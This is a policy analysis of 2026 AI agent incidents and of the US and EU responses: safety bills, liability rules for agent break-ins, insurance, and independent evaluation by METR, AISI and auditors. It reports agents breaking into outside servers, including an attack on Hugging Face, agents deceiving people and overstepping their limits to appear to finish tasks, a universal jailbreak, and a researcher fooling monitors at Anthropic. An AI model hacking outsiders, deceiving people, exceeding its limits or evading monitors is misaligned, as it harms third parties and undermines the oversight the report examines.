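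Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework much like the one California requires, including how they handle risk from internal use. Twice a year, a federally licensed auditor would check whether the developer complied and whether its framework was adequate. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them.

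Obernolte argues that one clear federal framework would protect Americans while keeping the country ahead in AI. Trahan's office describes the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" because their main standards would become national and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

Opponents mostly object to the bill's limits on the states. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum just as new harms are emerging. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI likes the bill's attention to loss of control but thinks its protections are too weak to justify overriding state law. The industry group NetChoice generally supports the effort but fears that the audits would expose trade secrets.

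Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) condemns the draft as a gift to large technology companies and lists harms the draft does not address, such as housing discrimination and harms from AI companions. This criticism is partly mistaken, because many state laws on such harms govern how AI is used and would remain in force. The group's objection to the timing is stronger, because states would lose their powers immediately, before the federal system had licensed auditors or written standards.

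The line between development and use would cause disputes over agents. A state rule that agents must ask before spending money looks like a rule on use, but a developer that could comply only by training the model differently might argue that the state was regulating development. After three years, the draft would end both its limits on the states and the authority of the federal centre that licenses the auditors. Unless Congress renewed them, the audits would lapse along with the limits.

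### Warner's bills and Anthropic's draft

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, announced a package of bills on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. One of them, the Secure AI Development Act, would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm. The security requirement matters because the agents at OpenAI, AISI and Irregular reached outsiders during tests, so a law that required more testing without making it safer could make such incidents more frequent.

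Warner's AI AGENT Act is unusual because it makes agents a legal category. It would oblige large online platforms to admit agents that act for consumers. In exchange, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC, protect users' data, avoid conflicts of interest and foreseeable harm, and keep auditable records. Users could not waive these protections. The bill would give legal force to something like the duty of loyalty that Stanford HAI proposed, and it would help the Lisbon traveller more than any frontier law. However, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. The firm also asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into the platforms.

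Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

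Court approval would protect developers from arbitrary bans, but the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent while the company held most of the evidence. OpenAI's own staff knew of the agents' message board in May and did not foresee the July break-in, so a court would have had little chance of recognising the danger earlier.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Uuk cites voter surveys as evidence that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the result, which gives the new majority a reason to act. Trahan will be in that majority, but so will Democrats who want to protect their states' laws. Any bill will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until a federal bill becomes law, the binding duties on American developers will come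 mainly from the states and the EU.

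## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

None of these duties compensates a victim. A company that breaks California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act pays its fine to the authorities, not to a business whose servers the company's agent damaged. To recover its losses, that business needs a rule of liability, which is a legal ground for making someone else pay.

Suppose a retailer in California deploys an agent to look for security faults in the retailer's own website, which is lawful. The agent also breaks into a server at a parcel company that has no connection with the retailer. It copies customers' addresses and disables the server for two days. The parcel company spends $300,000 on investigation and repairs and loses $200,000 in orders. Nobody at the retailer, the agent builder or the developer told the agent to break in or knew it was doing so.

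| Rule | What someone must prove | Main obstacle in this case |
|---|---|---|
| US computer-crime law | A person intended the unauthorised access | Nobody did |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused the loss | Several firms can blame one another |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | The developer holds the evidence |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss | The rule may not extend to AI agents |

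### Computer-crime law and the missing intent

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that the published reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout. But that substitution adds a person who meant to break in, and the real case has no such person. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute.

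Prosecutors face the same problem when they charge a company instead of a person. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, and an agent has no intent in the criminal-law sense. In June President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases of AI-enabled hacking, but the order did not change what prosecutors must prove.

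Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people as knowing something they deliberately avoided finding out. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, considers how far this could extend. A user who orders a break-in is in the same position as one who uses any other hacking tool. A user who gives a capable agent a vague task might be guilty if the break-in was foreseeable enough. If the agent departs from a clearly defined task, as the retailer's did, a prosecutor would need further evidence, such as proof that the retailer ignored warnings or switched off safety controls.

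Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after several such incidents AI companies can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do. This is persuasive about the general risk, but a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular server.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, rely instead on a CFAA provision that punishes recklessly causing damage. They argue that running a skilled hacking model with a network connection and its safeguards off could qualify. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the damage is not enough. They also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without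 further direction from him. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the retailer wanted its agent to stay on the retailer's own website.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation, so the parcel company would face the same question about intent. Amazon has had some success with such a claim against Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts with the customers' consent. A federal court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, although by late July the order was on hold during an appeal. The court focused on Amazon having expressly withdrawn permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. The parcel company, however, had no chance to object before the break-in.

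### Negligence and California's AB 316

The parcel company could sue for negligence without proving intent. It would have to prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. It has a good case against the retailer if the retailer ignored an alert, and against the developer if earlier tests had shown the model going beyond its assigned targets and the developer warned nobody. If every firm took reasonable care, the claim fails and the parcel company bears the loss.

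Even a careless defendant is usually liable only for harm it could have foreseen. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose, and a developer cannot predict a model's exact mistake in a new situation. Some scholars reply that foreseeing the general type of failure should be enough. After the incidents of 2026, a court could readily find break-ins by security-testing agents foreseeable in that sense. Yao takes the reply seriously but argues that it leaves the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties. If a retailer's agent caused harm, for example, the retailer would blame the model, while the developer would blame the retailer's settings.

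Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the fault. The retailer could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the parcel company's server by itself, but it could argue that no sensible precaution would have prevented the break-in, or that the developer deserves most of the blame. The parcel company must still prove carelessness, causation and loss.

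Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage. The parcel company's claim might therefore depend on whether a court regards a disabled server as damaged property.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard to define the care that developers owe. Under this standard, an agent should check its actions against the limits of its task (constraint verification), be open about what it does and does not know (epistemic transparency), confirm important steps as it works (runtime grounding), and keep a log that a court can examine (forensic logging).

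The log matters most because it can show where an agent departed from what its user authorised. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a talk or meetings for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to agree to a sponsorship. In the parcel company's case, a log might show whether the agent checked who owned the server. The defendants would probably hold that log, so the parcel company would have to obtain it from them.

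### Proving a defect from outside

Product liability focuses more on a company's product than on how carefully the company behaved. Bystanders can often claim as well as customers, which helps the parcel company. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, notes that US courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. Bexis (2025) observed in December that no court had yet ruled on liability in the lawsuits over AI chatbots.

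Product liability fits even less well when the developer never sold the model. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had kept for internal research, so Hugging Face would struggle to describe it as a defective product on the market.

If the retailer's agent counts as a product, the parcel company must show that it was defective. If the alleged defect is in the design, the company must often show that a safer design was available. Its server records show what the agent did, but not how the developer trained the model, what its tests found or which safeguards it rejected. If the lawsuit survives the early stages, the company can demand the developer's documents on these matters, but it would need experts to study them, and their fees might exceed the $500,000 at stake.

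In tests OpenAI ran after the July incident, the settings of its public products sharply reduced attacks on outside systems. A claimant needs this kind of evidence and could present it as proof that a safer design existed, but OpenAI ran and published the tests by choice.

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would ease the burden of proof for plaintiffs by letting a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific one. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which could include the incidents of 2026.

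Under the bill, the retailer would usually be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and in court, unless the retailer had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the retailer could have to pay in its place. That is hard on the retailer but gives the victim somebody to sue. The parcel company might still be unable to sue under the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as possible plaintiffs but does not mention companies, although the bill is supposed to address harm to businesses.

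### Europe's new directive and the one it withdrew

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes defects easier to prove. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

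These advantages apply to individuals, not companies. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for business, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December. Even if the parcel company were in Lyon, it could not recover its loss under the directive. Its customers could not claim merely because the agent had copied their addresses, though data protection law might help them. Someone could sue if an agent erased family photographs from their home computer.

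The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the parcel company because it aimed to make fault easier to prove in national courts, for companies as well as individuals. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, seeing no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after this year's incidents. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the protection of people and businesses. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act adequately addresses the risks of autonomous agents. The Act provides for penalties against careless developers, but not for compensating the parcel company.

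### Strict liability and where to limit it

Under strict liability, the parcel company would only have to prove that the agent caused its loss. American courts apply this rule to blasting and the storage of explosives, which remain dangerous even when people take care. A claimant would have to persuade a court that running an AI agent belongs in the same category, which seems unlikely for an agent that checks a shop's website.

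Strict liability spares victims an investigation and also gives firms a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence law, so it has little financial reason to run fewer risky tests. Under strict liability it must pay for every break-in, so it also has to consider whether a test is worth running. The most serious objection is that a developer could have to pay for harm it could not prevent, such as harm caused by a retailer's reckless settings. Yao warns that without a way to divide fault, developers could face unpredictable liability that discourages innovation or drives them to more lenient jurisdictions.

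Some proposals therefore reserve strict liability for the worst harm. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would limit it to serious physical injury or death. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply it to developers of frontier models but not to the firms and people who use them.

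The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the thresholds at no less than 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The parcel company's loss is far too small, but the model bill counts harm over any 12-month period together, so many smaller break-ins might reach a threshold. The bill would also void contracts that make other firms cover a frontier developer's losses. This would help agent builders and deployers, who have little ability to test or repair the model they buy.

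The parcel company would probably have its best claim under the CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the federal audit proposal. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, who would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The White House also wants developers to fear lawsuits, but it sees that fear as a reason not to write new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this view to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best assured when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

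There is a good case for relying on liability, because a firm that expects to pay for harm can choose the cheapest effective precautions, whereas a regulator has to predict which ones agents will need. Liability can also apply to firms too small for SB 53 to cover. But this argument works only if an agent's creators are liable. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody responsible for an agent's acts, even acts for which a person could go to prison.

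Weil's warning fits the parcel company's case well under criminal law. Under civil law it holds if every firm took reasonable care, or if the victim cannot prove that one of them didn't, but a retailer that ignored an alert might still have to pay. The White House's approach therefore needs some new legislation to work, even if that legislation does not tell developers how to build their models.

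Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced one such bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA to cover both the developers and the operators of agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Users would be responsible for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

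The parcel company would no longer have to prove that the developer intended the break-in. A developer that measures its models' hacking ability could hardly deny knowing about it, so a trial would mainly be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is a fair question in a claim for damages. But Murphy has raised the possibility of prison for executives, and the same question is a riskier basis for a criminal conviction because experts still disagree about which safeguards work. Hawley may also find it hard to win over his own party, since other Republicans at the September hearing mostly emphasised the need to keep up with China.

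### When a precaution pays

Even clear rules give a firm too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of $1 billion in harm from 2% to 0.5%. The precaution reduces expected harm by $15 million, from $20 million to $5 million, so society gains from it. But a developer under strict liability saves money by buying it only if the developer could pay a large enough share of the damages.

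| Most the firm can pay | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Saving minus the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | $5 million gain |
| $400 million | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million | $4 million loss |

The poorer firm does better without the precaution, because victims would bear the $600 million of harm that it could not pay for. In this example, the precaution is worthwhile only for a firm that can pay at least about $667 million ($10 million divided by 1.5%). Negligence law would not solve the problem, because even if victims were certain to prove carelessness, the poorer firm would save $10 million by omitting the precaution and add only $8 million to its expected payments.

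Rich firms also have less incentive to take precautions when victims cannot trace an agent to the firm responsible. If victims could identify that firm in only 60% of cases, the $15 million saving would fall to $9 million, less than the precaution costs. Agent identifiers could therefore help prevent harm as well as help victims claim compensation, provided the agents most likely to cause harm carry them.

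### What insurance could change

Insurance can restore the incentive if its price depends on the precautions a firm takes. Suppose the law required the poorer firm to insure the $600 million it could not pay itself. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $12 million without the precaution and $3 million with it. By taking the precaution, the firm would save $9 million on the premium and $6 million on its own expected payments, which adds up to the full $15 million. If the insurer could not tell whether the firm had taken the precaution, it would charge the same price either way. Victims would receive full compensation, but insurance would give the firm no further reason to make the accident less likely. An insurer would therefore need access to the developer's tests and incident records to price the risk properly.

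Insurers have responded to AI in opposite ways. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies.

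A general policy with the new exclusion might not cover the break-in, and a policy against poor performance might not either, because the agent could have tested the retailer's website well. The retailer would need cover for harm an agent does to strangers, whether or not the agent completes its task.

Very large losses are harder to insure, partly because one fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The Future of Life Institute believes that no insurer could absorb the worst harm from frontier AI. American nuclear law offers a possible template. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. In return, the law limits their liability. A fund for AI would have few members, but each would have a financial reason to check how carefully the others tested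 their models.

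## What can independent evaluators find out?

An insurer, court or regulator that wants to know how carefully a developer tested its agents must usually rely on the developer's own account. Independent evaluators, whom the developer neither employs nor controls, can confirm or correct that account through testing or investigation. How much they find out depends on the access they have, whether by the developer's permission or by law.

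| Work | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model with its misuse filters on and off, including the exact version the public will get |
| Assessing a company | Could agents that the company runs internally escape its control? | The best internal models, their written reasoning, and records of how staff use and monitor agents |
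| Investigating an incident | What did the agents do, and why? | Complete transcripts and logs, the staff involved, and the model itself |

An evaluator can test a model with little more than an account and computing power. Outsiders need more access to assess a company, because they must learn how it works and where its controls are weak. An investigation needs the most access, but that is also when the company has the most reason to keep outsiders away.

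### Tests of a single model

AISI tested the hacking ability and safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It took AISI's experts six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's account as evidence that the safeguards now worked.

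Nothing required OpenAI to act on the first test or wait for a second. Transformer accepts that the model may well have been safe, but objects that OpenAI made the final decision about its own product.

Contracts can also limit what evaluators examine and publish. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain an open-weight model to exceed its danger thresholds. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its text for approval. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which evaluators could publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

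### What agent builders publish about testing

Most agents have less published testing than GPT-5.5. The latest AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) has no information on outside testing for 23 of its 30 products. It lists documented outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. All three come from companies that train their own models.

A test of the model alone is a poor substitute for a test of the agent. No test of the Lisbon assistant's model would show that the assistant pays for flights before it looks at hotels, because that depends on the builder's instructions and tools. Yet only four of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy have published safety tests of the agent itself, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that works with almost no supervision,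 has no published tests of this kind.

Customers may learn very little even from a disclosed test. HubSpot names the security firm that tried to break into its Breeze agents but does not publish the method or the results. Some companies may have tested more than they disclose. Every company in the index had four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments.

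### METR's assessment of four companies

Pre-release testing reveals little about a model that a developer never intends to release. In February and March 2026, METR instead worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

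METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions that agents can take. To assess it, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

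To assess motive, meaning whether agents would attempt such actions, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

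METR judged opportunity by examining whether the companies' safeguards would stop an attempt. Monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's private notes, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately, and they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

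METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

"Plausibly" does not specify a probability, and the conclusion rests on judgement as well as measurement. Still, evaluators could not have reached it by testing a single model, because it depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model's abilities. METR considers periodic assessments of whole companies much more promising for this kind of risk than tests timed to a product launch. The July break-in supports that view, because an unreleased model did most of the damage.

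### Silent exits and redactions

METR admits that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any participant could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew. If companies with poor results are more likely to leave, the published assessment will make the industry look safer than it is.

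Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR's stated reason is that its work depends on good relations with the companies it evaluates.

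The lack of comparisons between companies may be the most damaging of these concessions. An insurer cannot use a finding about four companies together to set a premium for one of them, and a customer cannot use it to avoid the company with the weakest monitoring. But the arrangement was less restrictive than the 2025 review, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response to their comments.

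Reviewing a company's own risk assessment takes less work, but the company has already chosen most of the questions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a version of its risk report that included five passages it had removed from the public version. It also provided a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Such a review can show whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions.

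### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR began its investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research on 29 July, the day the parties agreed its terms. Greenblatt, of Redwood, worked with METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

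OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the ExploitGym evaluation had contributed to the behaviour.

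The agreement excluded from the investigation several questions of more interest to a regulator: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

The evaluators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model that had caused most of the damage. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

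The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report to the company. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

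Lack of time limited the investigators as much as lack of access. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious action without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

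The evaluators found a way to check the data that OpenAI had selected. They drew a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity during the main week. The check could not reveal activity that left no trace on the board, but it gives outsiders more reason to trust the data than OpenAI's assurance alone.

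### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics thought these terms made the word "independent" misleading. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could end the arrangement, withhold the free credits or invite nobody next time. The reader praised the investigators' work but criticized the company for taking credit for independent scrutiny while setting such restrictive terms. Another reader objected to the small team, the narrow dates and the use of a model implicated in the attack.

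Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Khlaaf points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

The investigators defend their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. They note that OpenAI was forthcoming, twice gave them more data and let them use its models faster. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident affected how they drafted and redacted the report. That concern is reasonable while access is voluntary, because a harsh report could lead companies to refuse future investigations.

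The investigators contradicted OpenAI's first public explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. This is some reason to trust them, since investigators beholden to OpenAI would have been unlikely to do so. But that finding concerned the agents' aims, and the investigators had agreed not to ask whether OpenAI had taken adequate care. Their investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI had controlled them.

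METR proposes that companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

### Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

A public body doesn't have to worry about losing a client, and it can handle classified information. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Developers trust it enough to let it test their models with the misuse filters off. But AISI gets the models under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News, so it too depends on the companies' goodwill.

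AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has much less money. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 8 November 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The computing credits for one investigation like the one at OpenAI would use up 4% of CAISSI's annual budget.

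In April the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that displease the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

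Both explanations are possible, and outsiders cannot tell a cautious evaluator from a silenced one while the centre publishes nothing. If it published its methods and results, they could notice when a conclusion did not match the evidence. AISI told the public about its own accident in July, which is a better sign of independence than its place in a government department.

### Auditors with a legal right of access

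Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring independent evaluation by law instead of leaving developers to invite it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and audits begin in 2028. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

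The act also requires auditors to have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. DLA Piper (2026) adds that auditors must get access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's rules on security and confidentiality. They assess whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The public gets a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

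Unlike METR's pilot, an Illinois audit would not let a company withdraw silently. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, who may want to please the developer in order to be hired again. Federal licensing, as proposed in the draft Great American AI Act, could exclude incompetent auditors but would not remove that incentive. A regulator could remove it by assigning auditors and charging developers for the audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations would be feasible.

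A compliance audit is also narrower than METR's assessment, because a company can pass it by following a lenient framework. Only the federal draft would have auditors judge the framework itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader standard, under which outsiders with deep access to confidential information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices. The paper argues that publication alone is not enough, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. The tests companies now allow resemble the lowest level, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), which covers the launch of AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

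The levels would help readers see how little some tests can prove. A company could not describe a two-week test through an ordinary account in the same terms as a year of testing with access to its internal systems. However, the proposal needs enough qualified auditors, and many people with the necessary skills work for the companies they would have to audit.

Some companies have voluntarily promised outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. It also urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. The best argument for requiring access by law is that a company can likewise withdraw a promise to admit auditors.

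### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Auditors and invited evaluators examine what their contracts cover. Academics, journalists and security researchers can look for problems that nobody thought to put in a contract, but they take legal risks. A researcher who tries to make an agent misbehave may violate its terms of service and lose their account, or face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that law. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on whether an agent is biased or overspends.

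In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Universities or non-profits could help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not admit only friendly researchers. Legislators could turn the promise into a legal defence, which would also protect people who study companies that refuse to make it.

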